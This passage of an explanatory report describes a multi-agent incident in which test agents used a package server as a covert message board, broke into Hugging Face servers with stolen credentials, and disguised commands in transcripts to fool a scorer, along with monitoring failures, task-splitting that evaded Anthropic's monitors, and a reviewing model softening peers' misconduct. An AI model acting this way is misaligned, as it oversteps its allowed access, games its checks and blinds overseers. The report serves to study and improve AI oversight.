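None of the agents told a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A developer who hopes one honest agent will expose the rest therefore needs to give agents a way to report problems, and probably to train them to use it.

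### What the monitors saw

OpenAI had several warnings before and after the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July crash were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
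| 5 July | An alert after the server crash led responders to an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

The breach took place between 11 and 13 July, in the long gap before the last alert. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

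A monitor can detect a problem without preventing it, as happened with the June warning. The monitor detected the activity and people identified the message board, but they let the agents continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The Cooperative AI Foundation states that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI's narrower account is that it deliberately left out the classifiers that block hacking, but its security tools did run. OpenAI also says the monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests.

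According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, the model that reviews actions in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These tests favoured the monitors, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. The agents also described their plans openly in their reasoning, which an agent hiding its aims would avoid.

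Records of actions were less reliable than records of reasoning. To fool the scorer, agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this method in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, so the two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, a monitor that relies on a record the agent can change fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

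Monitoring each agent separately can also miss an attack that is divided among them, which the Foundation illustrates with an earlier espionage campaign. A hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude split its attack into harmless-looking subtasks and assign them to subagents, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the tasks once they were split up. The subagents did not need to collude, or even to know what the attack was for. In the July incident, too, one agent found exposed passwords and others used them. A monitor that compared runs could have detected the same passwords appearing in tests that were supposed to be separate.

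It is less clear how much the agents gained from working together. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searching for software flaws as a team found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token. The Foundation argues that real attacks benefit more from cooperation, since one agent can use another's discovery. Wijk and colleagues believe the board reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

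### When a model investigates its peers

Collusion could also affect the investigation of an incident. A model asked to evaluate another agent might protect it, for example by leaving out evidence or describing bad behaviour too kindly. Wijk and colleagues faced this risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of their material, because Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves.

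The researchers found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

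This is weak evidence of protection. The researchers found no case in which Sol clearly lied, and a model that adopts the viewpoint of whatever it reads would produce the same lenient summaries. Giving the same transcripts to an unrelated model, or telling Sol that a human hacker had written them, would help distinguish the two explanations. Without such tests, the researchers' conclusions about how rarely agents tried to deceive people rest partly on the judgement of a model that had been involved.

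### A thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors when its more capable models use tools in training or tests, and it runs high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which could have side effects, given what happened when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents.

Anthropic used a similar combination of layers when it ran 1,000 agents in an experiment it published in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead divided up the work, and the helpers had instructions to expect assignments from it.

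| | OpenAI's tests in July | Anthropic's run |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between agents | Forbidden, but possible through the package server | Provided through a shared database and code repository |
| Connection out of the sandbox | A package server that could reach the internet | A gateway to the Claude service, the database and the repository |
| Check before an action | Production safeguards left out | A classifier on every command and file edit |
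| Monitoring | Security alerts, with no monitoring of reasoning | An offline monitor that reviewed every action |
| Task | Attack a program, sometimes with no known solution | Prove a theorem that agents had already proved |

The classifier covered more actions than the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets an agent edit most files in its working folder without review. The offline monitor could not block an action, but it could examine what the whole team had done. Much like OpenAI's message board, the shared database let any agent leave notes for the others, but Anthropic had chosen this channel and knew where to look for messages.

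A mathematics task is a weaker test of these protections. The agents had no impossible tasks to tempt them to cheat, because an earlier team had proved the theorem in September. They also had less to gain by deceiving a scorer, since the proof language Lean checks every step. The work did not require them to attack anything, so an attempt to break out of the sandbox would have stood out from their normal commands. In a hacking test, a classifier has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from other attacks.

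The agents had one possible reason to want internet access, because Anthropic had already published the September proof. But they were working towards a goal Anthropic had set, so cooperating was part of the job. A closer match to the July incident would include some statements that cannot be proved and a helper that posts orders as if it were the lead.
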